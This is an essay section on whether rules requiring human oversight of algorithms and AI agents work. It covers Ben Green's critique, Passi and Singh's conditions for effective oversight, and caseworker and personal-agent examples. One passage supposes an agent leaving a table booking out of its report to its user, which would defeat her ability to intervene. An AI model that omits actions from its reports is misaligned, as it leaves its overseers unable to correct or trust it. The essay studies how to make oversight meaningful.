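### Requiring a human, or removing one

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they depend on oversight that people mostly can't provide. It also argues that the policies let an agency introduce a flawed algorithm and point to the human overseer as the safeguard. The system then looks legitimate without being any better, and front-line officials take the blame that belongs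 to those who bought it.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review its case. By the same standard, the maker of a personal agent could not advertise "you stay in control" just because the agent has an approval button. The maker would have to show how many harmful actions its users stop.

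In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) reach a less drastic conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They find that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it and timely intervention, and that intervention is useful only with the other three. They want builders and deployers to share responsibility for creating those conditions. Benning could intervene because the agent told her about the table booking before the evening. If it had left the booking out of its report, she would have had the same authority but no chance to use it.

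This proposal is easier to carry out in a laboratory than at home. A laboratory can train its staff, limit what an agent may change and decide who monitors it. A private user has no employer to do this, so most of the work falls to the agent's maker.

One reply to Green is that taking the human out removes the last person who can object. Only the studio owner knew that her client was grieving, so only she could have stopped the invoice reminder for that reason. In a benefits office, a caseworker who has met a family may see that the algorithm has confused that family with another. Even if she catches only one such mistake in five, the family in that case keeps its income.

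This is a good argument for keeping the caseworker's power to object, but not for treating her presence as proof that the system is safe. Green wants institutions to justify both the algorithm and the oversight, and his proposal would still let a caseworker refuse a bad decision. She also needs time to look at the case and a boss who won't punish her for refusing. The agency should remain liable for the mistakes she misses, because otherwise it could save money by giving her less time for each case.
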